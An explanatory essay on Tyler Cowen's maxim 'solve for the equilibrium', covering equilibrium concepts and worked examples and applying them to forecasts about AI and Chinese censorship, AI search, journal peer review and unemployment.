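# Tyler Cowen's "Solve for the Equilibrium" and Forecasts About AI

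## What the maxim says and where it comes from

Tyler Cowen is an American economist at George Mason University in Virginia and faculty director of its Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets. Since 2003 he has written the blog *Marginal Revolution* with his colleague Alex Tabarrok.

"Solve for the equilibrium" is one of the blog's catchphrases. David A. Price (2022), who interviewed Cowen for the Richmond Fed's magazine, explained it as "figure out where this situation is going to end up." This is correct but leaves out the method that the word "equilibrium" implies. An equilibrium is a state in which no one involved has a reason to change what they are doing, given what the others do. To solve for it, a forecaster works out how everyone affected by a change will respond, then how they will respond to each other, and predicts where they will stop adjusting. A forecaster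 making a static forecast instead changes one thing and assumes that everyone's behaviour stays the same.

### How Cowen uses the phrase

Marginal Revolution's *MR vocabulary guide* (2009), Cowen's list of the blog's private vocabulary, does not include the phrase. The blog's search page, *Results for "solve for equilibrium"*, now lists 219 posts, though a few contain the words without using them as the maxim. In most of the posts, Cowen quotes a news story, puts the phrase in the title or the last line, and adds no further comment.

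In April 2019, for instance, New York had approved congestion pricing, a charge for driving into the busiest part of Manhattan. Marginal Revolution's *Solve for the (tri-state) equilibrium* (2019) quotes a newspaper report that officials across the river in New Jersey were vowing revenge, and that the mayor of Jersey City wanted to toll New Yorkers coming the other way. Cowen adds no comment, and a reader who tries to solve for the equilibrium has to ask whether New Jersey would really retaliate, how New York would respond, and how many commuters would have switched to the train by then.

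Sometimes the people affected by a policy have already solved for the equilibrium themselves. In March 2020 the US government quarantined passengers from the cruise ship Grand Princess at an Air Force base and promised to test all of them for Covid-19. Marginal Revolution's *Most Grand Princess passengers not tested* (2020) quotes a report that 568 of the 858 passengers screened had declined the test. They were due for release after 14 days, but a positive result would have extended their stay. "They solved for the equilibrium," Cowen wrote, and he told readers to interpret the resulting data accordingly. Passengers who suspected they were infected had the most reason to decline, so the 290 who accepted were probably healthier than the rest. A static forecaster would have expected 858 results and an accurate infection rate.

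Cowen does not always know the answer when he uses the phrase. He introduced a story on Marginal Revolution about third vaccine doses in a Virginia county by writing that he was "genuinely unsure how this one is going to play out." He also uses the phrase to criticize other people's reasoning. During the pandemic he linked on the blog to a list of ten arguments against immunity passports, documents that would have given people who had recovered from Covid more freedom to move about. Cowen granted that these were the arguments to make, but objected that the critics had never solved for the equilibrium without formal passports, so they had nothing to compare the passports with. Employers and airlines might, for example, have invented cruder checks of their own. A forecaster judging the effect of a change therefore has to work out the equilibrium both with and without it.

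Cowen has put the same prompt to news about AI, including a story on Chinese internet censorship.

### Equilibrium in economics

Economists use the word "equilibrium" in several ways. The simplest is partial equilibrium, in which one market adjusts while all others are held fixed. If frost kills part of the coffee crop, the price rises, and drinkers buy less and growers elsewhere sell more until the amount for sale equals the amount people want to buy. In general equilibrium, all markets adjust together, along with wages, incomes and investment. Coffee drinkers switch to tea, which raises the price of tea, and tea pickers earn more and spend some of it on coffee.

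The general version goes back to Léon Walras, who in the 1870s described an economy as a set of simultaneous equations, one for each market. Cowen's monograph *The Marginal Revolution* (2026) traces modern price theory to Walras and two other economists. Walras did not prove that his equations have a solution. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu did so in 1954, under conditions that include buyers and sellers too small to influence prices and no large economies of scale. Their theorem shows that a set of prices exists at which every market clears, but it doesn't establish whether there is only one such set or whether a real economy would reach it.

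In Arrow and Debreu's model, nobody needs to think about anybody else, because prices carry all the information. New York and New Jersey, however, each have to guess what the other will do. John Nash defined a strategic equilibrium for such cases in 1950. Now called a Nash equilibrium, it is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player would gain by changing only their own. A beginners' glossary from the University of Chicago defines it in terms of belief, as a situation where nobody thinks they would benefit by changing, though they could be wrong.

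Cowen's thinking owes a good deal to this strategic branch. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Tyler Cowen* page lists Thomas Schelling as the adviser for Cowen's 1987 Harvard thesis. Schelling shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics for work on conflict and cooperation, much of it about threats, promises and what each side expects of the other. When Schelling died, Cowen called him "a true role model" in Marginal Revolution's *Thomas Schelling has passed away* (2016).

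Cowen himself has linked the catchphrase to Thomas Schelling. In January 2020 Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops and claimed to have killed 80 Americans, while US officials reported no casualties. Cowen reasoned on Marginal Revolution that a government that can make up a story of revenge has less need to take revenge, so threats of painful retaliation become less credible. He wrote, "All in the tradition of Thomas Schelling of course," and then added the catchphrase.

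### The maxim as a procedure

Cowen leaves the working to his readers. Set out in full, it comes to six steps:

1. Name the change.
2. List the actors, meaning everyone with a reason to respond to it.
3. Trace how each of them would respond if the others stood still.
4. Trace how each responds to the responses of the others.
5. Stop when no one wants to move.
6. Ask how long all this takes, and whether there is another resting point at which it could have ended.

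Suppose, as a first exercise, that 4,000 people drive to work each morning. N of them use a highway, where the trip takes 20 + N/100 minutes because every extra car slows the others. The rest use a back road that always takes 45 minutes. Drivers switch to whichever route is faster until both take the same time. This happens when 20 + N/100 = 45, which gives N = 2,500.

Now the state widens the highway, and the trip becomes 20 + N/200 minutes. A static forecaster assumes the same 2,500 drivers will use it and predicts a trip of 20 + 12.5 = 32.5 minutes, which saves them 12.5 minutes and saves no one else anything. But the 1,500 people on the back road switch to the faster route. With all 4,000 cars on it, the highway takes 20 + 20 = 40 minutes. That is still faster than the 45-minute back road, so no one switches back, and everyone saves 5 minutes.

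The static forecaster predicted that drivers would save a total of 31,250 minutes each morning (2,500 × 12.5), but they save 20,000 (4,000 × 5). The forecaster also wrongly predicted that the former back-road drivers would save nothing.

This answer still assumes a fixed number of drivers. If the shorter trip draws people from the train, the highway slows further. A thousand new drivers would bring it to 5,000 cars and the trip back to 45 minutes, eliminating the time saved, although the new drivers would presumably still benefit from the road. How many actors to include is a matter of judgment, and the same judgment separates partial from general equilibrium.

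An equilibrium need not be a good outcome either. Before the widening, total travel time would have been lowest with 1,250 cars on the highway, half the number that chose it. Drivers consider their own delay but ignore the delay they cause others. A toll that they valued the same as 12.5 minutes of their time would reduce the number to 1,250, at which point one more car would delay the others by a total of 12.5 minutes. In the monograph, Cowen likewise says that the ideal congestion fee equals the cost a car imposes on other drivers.

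The highway has a single equilibrium because it becomes less attractive as more people use it. There may be several equilibria when an action becomes more attractive as more people take it. The standard example is the bank run, which Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig modelled in 1983. Cowen explained their model on Marginal Revolution when they won the Nobel prize in 2022. Banks hold loans, which are hard to sell quickly, and owe deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time. This works as long as the customers do not all withdraw their money at once.

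Suppose a hundred customers jointly own a bank, and each has deposited $1,000. The bank's loans will be worth $110,000 if it holds them to the end, but only $60,000 if it has to sell them today. A customer who expects the others to wait should wait too, and collect $1,100 instead of $1,000. If she expects the others to withdraw their money today, she should try to withdraw hers first, because the bank pays first come, first served, and will run out after paying sixty people. Everyone waiting and everyone rushing to withdraw are therefore both equilibria. The bank is equally sound and the incentives are the same in both, and only the customers' expectations of each other differ, so a forecaster who knows everything about the bank's loans still cannot say which outcome will occur.

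This is a case of multiple equilibria, meaning there is more than one possible resting point, and expectations or history determine which one is reached. If the government guarantees the deposits, customers have no reason to run, because their money is safe whatever the others do. The fourth step then applies again, because, as Cowen notes, bankers who have such a guarantee may take too many risks.

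### Whether real systems settle

*Cult of equilibrium*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, criticizes the whole practice of solving for the equilibrium. The post grants that the phrase is "a nice sentiment" but objects that it has become a mantra. The equilibrium is the state a system would reach if everybody left it alone after one intervention, but people rarely do that. They look at the results after a while and make corrections before the equilibrium arrives. Modern fighter planes, for example, are unstable by design, which makes them agile, and an onboard computer keeps them in the air by making thousands of small corrections a second. Steel tools are useful even though they would be piles of rust at chemical equilibrium. The post accepts unstable systems as long as people know they are unstable and can keep correcting them.

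(The post also cites the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each do better by confessing whatever the other does, and calls the Nash equilibrium the worst result for everyone. That is a little loose. Both would be better off if both kept silent, but the worst result for either one is to keep silent while the other confesses.)

The obvious reply is that whoever makes the corrections is also an actor and belongs on the list in step two. An engineer predicting how the plane flies has to analyse the airframe and the computer together, and together they hold a steady course. Similarly, the hammer's owner will keep oiling it as long as it is worth more than the oil. Someone who forecasts rust has left out the owner, and the maxim is meant to prevent that mistake.

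This works well when the person making corrections has known aims and acts predictably, as a central bank with an inflation target more or less does. New York's toll is a harder case. The Regulatory Review's *Tolls, Tradeoffs, and Interstate Commerce* (2025) traces what happened after the state approved the plan in March 2019. New Jersey fought it in federal court. Governor Kathy Hochul paused the plan and later revived it, and drivers paid the first toll on January 5, 2025, almost six years after Cowen's post. A reader in 2019 could have guessed that New Jersey would retaliate somehow, but hardly anyone could have foreseen that a politician who was not yet governor would stop the plan and then restart it. Understanding New Jersey's and Hochul's motives would have been little help in predicting when the toll would start.

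So the part of the objection about speed still stands. CORE Econ, a free online textbook, uses the term "adjustment gap" for the lag between a change in the labour market and the economy's arrival near its new equilibrium. If another change comes before the gap closes, the equilibrium moves before the economy gets there. *Equilibrium reasoning* (2008), a post on the philosophy of social science blog Understanding Society, adds that a system can also miss its equilibrium by overreacting. When producers respond too strongly to each price, the price may keep swinging between too high and too low. The first five steps identify only the equilibrium, and in such cases a forecaster also needs to know the path the system will take.

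Putting everyone on the list has another drawback. Adolfo Laurenti, a former student of Cowen's, recalled him telling a macroeconomics class that one can think of markets as always, sometimes or never in equilibrium, and that "always" and "never" are much closer to each other than either is to "sometimes." Cowen confirmed the remark in a 2014 post, *Equilibrium vs. disequilibrium?*, and added only that he had meant it as a "Quinean point."

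The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued that evidence never tests a statement in isolation, so people can keep any statement if they adjust enough of their other beliefs. On that reading, "always in equilibrium" and "never in equilibrium" can each fit whatever happens. Economists who say "always" count slow information and the cost of moving as part of the equilibrium, while those who say "never" count them as the reason there isn't one. Only economists who say "sometimes" need a test that could tell the two states apart. A forecaster who answers every failed prediction by adding another actor is doing the same as the economists who say "always," and no longer risks being wrong.

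### Cowen's doubts and Kiesling's answer

Cowen makes a similar distinction in his 2026 monograph on marginalism, the idea that people decide by weighing a little more of one thing against a little less of another. He separates a tautological version, which fits any choice, from an intuitive version, which adds a guess about which incentive matters in the case at hand. If the guess turns out wrong, only the guess is refuted. The same distinction applies to "Solve for the equilibrium." A failed forecast discredits the list of actors and the guesses about their responses, but not the maxim. A case can still test whether the maxim helped anyone guess better.

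In the monograph, Cowen says that price theory, the practice of explaining events with a few basic economic concepts that a person can hold in mind, is in decline nearly everywhere. He sometimes asks price-theory questions of job candidates from leading graduate programmes, and well over half the time he gets no really good answer.

Finance worries him more, because economists have excellent data there and strong reasons to get things right. An earlier generation explained a share's return by its risk, using the intuitive equilibrium argument that risky shares must pay more because investors dislike risk. In 1992 Eugene Fama and Kenneth French found that the standard measure of that risk did not explain returns. Cowen then cites a recent machine-learning model by Antoine Didisheim and colleagues, which uses 360,000 factors, far more than anyone can hold in mind, and cuts pricing errors by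 54.8 percent relative to the classic six-factor model. "Economic intuition, RIP," Cowen writes, and he ends the chapter by saying he suspects such intuitions may never have been very strong.

The economist Lynne Kiesling answered about a week later, in Knowledge Problem's *AI, Price Theory, and the Future of Economics Research*. Kiesling accepts that much empirical work no longer connects with intuitive theory, but denies that marginal reasoning is fading as a result. In Kiesling's view, tradeoffs remain, but AI has moved them. When coding, literature searches and routine statistics become cheap, the scarce and valuable skill is judgment about which questions to ask and which mechanisms matter. Journals will have more papers to filter, and young economists will need another way to learn their trade, because AI now does the small tasks they used to learn from. Kiesling argues that foreseeing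 these changes requires asking what became cheaper, what became more expensive, and where the bottleneck moved.

Kiesling is in effect solving for the equilibrium of the economics profession, and the result is plausible, but it does not quite meet Cowen's point. Even if tradeoffs govern the world, machines can be better than people at predicting where those tradeoffs lead, and the finance results are evidence that they are. Cowen also cites research in which language models matched crowds of human forecasters on one-off events such as wars. This is a reply to the objection that finance is special because stock markets produce enormous amounts of data, while a congestion charge happens once. He expected the models to be much better within a year, and they are. Kiesling's argument is stronger when applied to choosing the question, because someone still has to notice that New Jersey belongs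 on the list. Neither side offers a test of whether people or machines do that better.

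## Forecasts about online information and Chinese censorship

Cowen has used the phrase "solve for the equilibrium" about AI news several times, and some of the posts are old enough to check against what happened. In some posts he traces a few people's responses, and in others he leaves the reader to work out all of them.

### The Great Firewall

China's government uses the Great Firewall, a system of filters and blocks, to control what people in the country can reach online. On March 21, 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, Cowen predicted that the firewall would collapse. Marginal Revolution's *Yes, the Chinese Great Firewall will be collapsing* (2023) quotes a news story about Fang Bingxing, whom many consider the firewall's chief designer. Fang warned that chatbots could enclose people in an "information cocoon" and manipulate their views.

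Cowen thought Fang had understood the point, though he himself would have put it differently. He argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are so useful that people in China will seek out the best ones, which China will not be censoring. He also began, but did not finish, a sentence about the time when people could train good models on a single GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI, and keep them on a phone. His point was presumably that a government cannot block a file on a phone the way it blocks a website. The post ends, "Solve for the political equilibrium."

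Cowen gave his answer in the title and then asked readers to work it out. He traced how users would respond but not how the government would, which is the political part. He set no date, so the forecast could still come true, but China's firewall is still in place more than three and a half years later.

The government responded by licensing chatbots. In July 2023 Chinese regulators issued rules requiring companies that offer chatbots to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and, in most cases, pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. That month, in *China notes, July ’23* (2023), Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, wrote that the state used AI for censorship and facial recognition while keeping chatbots from most of the population: "the state is guarding them for itself." Around 2018 Cowen had applied the phrase "solve for the equilibrium" to a story, collected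 on Marginal Revolution, about police in Shenzhen who used face recognition to shame jaywalkers on large screens and planned to fine them by text message. He called the report speculative but "not impossible." Cowen's 2023 post considers only how AI can help people get around censors, though it can also help the censors.

Wang did see the pressure Cowen was counting on. The longer most Chinese people went without these tools, he wrote, the greater the risk that the country would fall behind. His minimum test was whether Chinese consumers would have homegrown alternatives to ChatGPT by the end of 2023. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the public that August, with regulators' approval. The government had found a way to give people useful models without letting in uncensored ones.

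This worked because Chinese developers turned out to be good. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to the best American reasoning models, and its chatbot declined to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Cowen's argument depends on foreign models being the best, or at least much better than domestic ones. It also depends on what people want a model for. Language Log's *ChatGPT-4* reproduced Cowen's forecast the day it appeared. In the comments, Jonathan Smith doubted that ChatGPT was a tool for processing information at all, and listed romance stories, real estate ads and college acceptance letters as its practical uses. He underestimated the technology, but his examples show a gap in the forecast. Someone who wants an ad or a piece of code loses little to political censorship, so a good domestic model removes most of their reason to get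 around the firewall. People looking for forbidden information still have a reason, but many of them were already using software to get around it before 2023.

Forecasts also had to account for American companies. OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in mainland China, and in July 2024 it began blocking developers there from building on its models. Chinese users who wanted the best foreign systems therefore had to get around company restrictions as well as government censorship.

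The remark about phones has held up better. Small models run on phones and laptops, although nobody trains a competitive one on a single chip. Many of the best small models are Chinese and have censorship trained in, but anyone with the skill can retrain a downloaded copy. The American company Perplexity did this with R1 in February 2025 and published a version that answers the forbidden questions. This is the best evidence for Cowen's view. It shows that uncensored copies of Chinese models can exist, but not whether many people in China use them.

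Cowen's aside in the same post did better than his main forecast. "Oddly," he wrote, "some of us might be seeking out the Chinese LLM too!" In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were using Chinese models. Their examples, according to the news site The Record, include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. These companies chose Chinese models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, because the models are cheap, easy to customize and good. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that open-source models were 90 percent cheaper than closed models of the same intelligence, though that figure covers open models from every country.

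This makes sense if buyers mostly care about practical value, as Cowen assumed Chinese users did. The political equilibrium is unsettled in the United States too. The House chairs call the models a security risk and want to keep them out of federal contract work, and companies that build on them now have to guess whether Congress will agree.

### AI between users and websites

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, Cowen wrote a Bloomberg column predicting that people would use most internet services through AI. Marginal Revolution's *How AI will change everything on the internet* (2022) excerpts it at length. He predicted that "less than two years from now, maybe," he would say his topics aloud and get back a readable remix of Twitter. The AI would also make its own recommendations, such as telling him that he really needed to read about Russia that day. People would often ask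 an AI their questions instead of using Google.

Cowen considered more responses here than in the firewall post. He expected Google and Facebook to survive but be used less directly, as blogs had survived when readers began reaching them through Twitter. Public intellectuals who were good at promoting themselves on social media might lose their advantage, and "promoting oneself to the AI" would become a new skill. On the blog, he asked readers to imagine requesting "a Tyler take" on something, and added, "Solve for the whole equilibrium!" He hinted that far more institutions count as aggregators than his readers would guess.

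Cowen was right about the direction and close on the timing. The two years ended in October 2024. By then hundreds of millions of people had tried ChatGPT, and Google had been putting AI summaries above its search results in the United States since May. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. Some of the difference in clicks on ordinary results may come from the kinds of searches that produce summaries, but it is what Cowen's forecast implies would happen if people kept using Google but clicked through to other sites less often.

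The active assistant took longer to arrive. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced one that researched a user's interests overnight and delivered a briefing in the morning. An analysis on Marginal Revolution describes another launch that month, which let users buy goods without leaving a ChatGPT conversation. Shops are aggregators too, so the shopping launch fits Cowen's closing hint.

The new skill also exists, and researchers named it "generative engine optimization" in 2023. They found that adding statistics and quotations to a web page could make it noticeably more prominent in AI answers. Companies now sell such optimization as a service.

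Cowen said much less about the people who own the material. In the full column, which Gulf News reprinted, he left open "how the AIs will choose and credit underlying content." Twitter, his main example, ended free access to its data for outside programmers in early 2023. Later that year Elon Musk, who had bought the company, launched a chatbot called Grok that could draw on its posts. Cowen had imagined the remix coming from "somebody's version of AI," and Musk had good reason to make sure that AI was his own.

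Publishers had a similar problem. A site funded by advertising earns nothing from a reader who gets the answer from an AI instead, so its owner has to block the AI companies, charge them, or stop producing the material. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, while other publishers sold licences. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, began blocking AI companies' crawlers by default for new customers. Whether Cowen's prediction that the underlying services would survive holds depends on how these disputes end, because someone has to pay for the pages that the AI summarizes.

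A few months before the column, Cowen had used the phrase in a post about Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who believed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Marginal Revolution's *Are we entering an Age of Oracles?* (2022) predicts that many people will treat AI programs as oracles whether or not the programs are conscious, and will disagree about them as people always have about religious oracles. The post imagines a debate over which oracle to heed and ends, "Solve for the equilibrium, as they say." Cowen didn't say what the equilibrium would be, so there is little to check except the timing. He expected AI to write, speak and draw as well as people "a few decades from now," but it took a few years.

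### Refine and the flood of papers

In August 2026 Cowen applied the phrase to his own profession. Marginal Revolution's *Solve for the (Refine) equilibrium* (2026) quotes an announcement that the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society, two leading publishers of economics journals, now use Refine, an AI tool that checks papers for technical errors. Cowen added two links but gave no answer, so the analysis that follows is not his.

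Rousseau (2026), in *Annual Elections and Other Announcements*, told the association's members that its journals would run Refine only on papers that have received, or are close to receiving, an invitation to revise and resubmit. Editors will not use it to judge a paper's importance or to screen submissions in bulk, and authors can ignore any suggestions they do not find useful. In a static forecast, the journals receive the same papers as before, the published ones contain fewer mistakes, and reviewers save some time.

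But authors can run a checker themselves before an editor sees the paper. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had already tried offering authors optional AI feedback, which Woodruff announced in *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC*. If every author uses a checker, none of them gains an advantage over the others. In the model in *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026), polishing a paper with AI helps one author relative to the rest but does not change the overall acceptance rate, and editors get less informative reviews. Authors can also use AI to write more papers, which matters more for reviewers.

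Suppose a checker cuts the work of reviewing a paper from ten hours to eight. A journal with 100 submissions then needs 800 hours of reviewing instead of 1,000, but if submissions rise to 125, the saving is gone. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) works out the general condition. In its model, authors submit a marginal paper if (1 − ζ)V exceeds the effort it takes them, where V is what they gain from reaching a human reviewer and ζ is the chance that an AI screen stops the paper first. They submit fewer of these papers when the screen improves and more when writing gets easier. Review gets faster only if the time AI saves, including on papers it screens out, exceeds the human work on the extra submissions. The papers most likely to cancel the saving are those that are correct but not very important, because they would pass a technical check. The association does not use Refine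 to screen papers before human review.

STOC is an example of how large the response can be. The conference received about 800 submissions in each of the two years before 2027. The 2027 committee wrote in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI had made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. It expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more if it did nothing. It limited each author to five papers, ended anonymous submission, made the papers public and allowed everyone, including reviewers, to use AI. The public list on the STOC site has 1,665 papers. Reviewers would have to spend a little less than half as long on each paper to keep the total reviewing time the same.

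The committee had considered how authors would respond, and the total still exceeded its range. A cap of five probably restrains only a few very productive people. It does nothing about a thousand others who each submit one more paper than last year or submit for the first time.

The committee's other main measure makes it harder to get a paper accepted without understanding it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to appear in a 20 to 30 minute video explaining the work, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Authors can use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. The requirement may work for a while, but an author can memorize a script, and reviewers do not have to watch the video.

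These numbers come from computer science, and economics has so far seen a smaller surge. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, estimates that AI writing appears in 25 to 50 percent of economics working papers, but describes the growth in submissions as "less dramatic" than the general mood suggests. Goldsmith-Pinkham argues that AI researchers have many new questions as well as new tools, while economists have mainly gained the tools. Economists are also used to defending papers in front of colleagues, he argues, which makes it harder to submit one they barely understand. Political science may be a closer guide. The American Journal of Political Science's *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) reports a 19 percent rise in submissions in a year and limits each person to three in any twelve months. The editors knew of nobody in recent years who had published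 more than three papers there within twelve months, so they expect to lose very little.

Economics editors who wait may find the problem harder to reverse. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) cites a model by Bergstrom and Gross in which extra submissions strain reviewers, tired reviewers make more mistakes, and those mistakes encourage people to take a chance on more submissions. As with the bank run, the same journal could then settle in a good state or a bad one. Editors can reduce submissions with a quota or a fee. Lawford (2026) points out in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* that a quota makes authors pick their own best manuscripts, which gives the editor some information, but it also forces someone with an unusually good year to hold papers back. A fee avoids that problem but can price other authors out entirely.

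A forecaster who lists only authors, reviewers and editors will probably miss newcomers. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models readers who trust authors with a high reputation, ignore those with a low one, and check only papers by authors in between. As the effort of writing falls to zero, the share of papers they check shrinks toward zero, and they use a paper only if its author's reputation is above a fixed threshold. STOC reviewers can now see authors' names. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, has gone further for 2027 by limiting people who have never published at a major conference in the field to one paper each, while allowing established authors up to 20.

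## Forecasts of mass unemployment

A common fear is that AI will leave people in most jobs without work, although it may create more work for economics editors.

To make the static forecast behind this fear, a forecaster lists the tasks in an occupation, judges which of them AI can do, and subtracts the same share of the jobs. The method has considerable merit because it starts from what the technology can do, which researchers can measure, and because an employer whose staff suddenly need half the time may well keep only half the staff. If AI can eventually do every task, this method implies that no jobs will remain.

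Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) compares such warnings with one from 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. US regulators have cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, but radiologists are in short supply, partly because the population is ageing. Besides reading scans, radiologists check them against the patient's history, decide how urgent each case is and sign the report.

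### What Cowen predicts

Cowen told a conference in New York in May 2026 that AI "will not bring mass unemployment" but "will change most jobs." Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* that Cowen estimated 40 to 50 percent of US GDP, including government, higher education and healthcare, will be "very slow to adjust." He therefore expects AI to raise annual growth from 2 percent to 2.5 percent. Over 30 years, that extra growth would make the economy about 16 percent larger than without it, and Cowen thinks it would keep the US debt manageable.

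Other forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary enormously. In *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, Harford (2025) contrasts two of them. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year, while the research group Epoch AI has suggested that growth could exceed 20 percent under certain conditions.

Cowen expects elite professionals, such as lawyers, consultants and finance partners, to lose status. On EconTalk (2026), the economist Russ Roberts's podcast, he imagined a consulting partner on $1.4 million a year having to move to Houston for a $300,000 job at an energy company. The partner would still have a good job, but belongs to an influential group that will hate the change. Cowen worries most that AI will make politics worse and that bad politics will then damage the economy.

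He argues in the spirit of "solve for the equilibrium" without using the phrase. Slow institutions alone are not enough to justify his figure of 2.5 percent growth. If half the economy grew by 2 percent a year and the other half by 20, the whole economy would at first grow by 11 percent. For growth to be only 2.5 percent, something must also hold back the half that adopts AI quickly.

### How prices, spending and jobs adjust

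The first adjustment is in prices. Suppose a service takes 10 hours of work at $50 an hour, so it costs $500. AI cuts the work to 4 hours and adds $20 of computing, which brings the cost to $220. A static forecaster predicts 60 percent fewer hours of work. But if competition brings the price down with the cost, customers will buy more. How much more depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If e is the same at every price and wages stay fixed, total hours become

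0.4 × (500/220)^e

times their old level. For a business that used to sell 100 of these services, with 1,000 hours of work, the results are:

| Elasticity of demand | Services sold | Hours of work | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (static forecast) | 100 | 400 | −60% |
| 0.5 | 151 | 603 | −40% |
| 1 | 227 | 909 | −9% |
| 1.5 | 343 | 1,370 | +37% |

Hours break even at an elasticity of about 1.12. The figure is above 1 because some of what customers spend now pays for computing.

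Cash machines, for example, cut the number of tellers in a US bank branch from 21 to 13, according to 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI*. That made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and total teller employment rose for two decades. Later, customers moved to online banking and the number of tellers fell.

Extra demand then meets bottlenecks in whatever has not become cheaper. In The Economist's *What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?* (2025), Cowen said that the stronger AI is, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you." The factors he named were energy, regulation, data, sluggish institutions and human stupidity. In an earlier post, *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, he gave the example of AI producing ten times as many good ideas for drugs. Faster discovery would add few new drugs until the US drug regulator sped up its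 approvals.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes an illustrative calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 percent. Spread over 35 years, that gain is half a percentage point a year, the same as Cowen's figure.

Cowen also expects bottlenecks to create many of the new jobs. In *Seven Ways to Avoid Losing Your Job to AI* (2026), a column for The Free Press, he recommends biomedicine, running experiments, gathering data and hands-on work in energy. More drug ideas mean more clinical trials, and someone has to run them, persuade regulators and accept legal liability. He would not be surprised if healthcare grew from slightly under 20 percent of the US economy to more than 30 percent over several decades.

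Customers also spend what they save. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, they used to pay $50,000 for 100 services and now pay about $33,200 for 151, which leaves them $16,800. If they spend it on things made entirely by people earning $50 an hour, it pays for 337 hours of work, most of the 397 hours lost. If they spend it on land or electricity, it pays for far fewer hours. A forecast that includes these other markets uses general rather than partial equilibrium analysis.

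On EconTalk, Cowen relied on Say's law, the idea that producing goods generates the income to buy them. He granted that the law fails if people hoard money instead of spending it, but thought this implausible in an economy full of fascinating new things to buy. That is a good answer to the fear that nobody will be able to afford what AI produces, but it doesn't settle how the income will be divided between workers and the owners of machines.

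Some of the spending will go to firms and tasks that do not exist yet. Cowen expects small teams to build large companies, whose projects will create jobs. He also expects more entertainers and athletes, and more government lawyers, because people will insist on writing the laws about AI themselves. Some new jobs are simpler. For example, Marginal Revolution (2026) noted that people were being hired to close the doors of Waymo's driverless taxis.

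Cowen says that nobody in the early Industrial Revolution could have predicted podcasters. History supports him so far. Machines took over nearly all the farm work that most people once did, yet AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* puts real income per US worker at about 25 times its late 18th-century level. But a forecast of jobs that nobody can name is hard to prove wrong, so Cowen's forecasts of specific jobs are more useful.

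Wages adjust too, and it is not possible to tell from a count of automated tasks whether they will rise or fall. Computers took over similar routine work from accounting clerks and inventory clerks. In *Whose job is safe from AI?*, Harford (2025) reports that the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson found that accounting clerks' wages then rose while inventory clerks' wages fell. The accounting clerks had kept the part of the job that needed expertise, which the inventory clerks had lost.

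### Comparative advantage and the ceiling on pay

Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, uses comparative advantage to address what happens if AI becomes better than people at everything. The person who gives up the least of other goods to make something has the comparative advantage in making it. In his example, Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, and Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Betty therefore gives up 2 carrots for each banana, while Adam gives up 4. If a new technology makes Adam ten times as productive, he can grow 80 carrots or 20 bananas, more of either than Betty can. But he still gives up 4 carrots for each banana, so Betty should still grow the bananas.

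For workers and AI, Hendrickson turns this into a rule. People do task *j* whenever

w/L(j) < c/A(j)

where w is the wage, c is the price of a unit of computing, and L(j) and A(j) are how much of the task a worker and a unit of computing can do.

Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and can write one report or make one repair in an hour. A unit of computing costs $100 and can produce 50 reports or 5 repairs. With AI, a report then costs $2 and a repair costs $20, so the worker is more expensive at both. Hendrickson replies that prices will change. Employers want fewer workers and more computing, so wages fall relative to the price of computing until people are cheaper at something. At a wage of $19, the worker gets the repairs. The wage could also stay at $30 if demand pushed the price of a unit of computing above $150.

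The same rule also limits pay. The worker keeps the repairs only while the wage is below c × L(j)/A(j), or $20, the cost of the computing that would do the job instead. If AI improves until $100 of computing makes 50 repairs, the limit drops to $2. Everyone willing to work for $2 an hour could still have a job, so a forecast of no mass unemployment would be correct. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a post on LessWrong, argues that comparative advantage implies "nothing about the wages, number of jobs, or the distribution of gains." Hendrickson concedes that having a job would be little comfort if everyone lived at subsistence.

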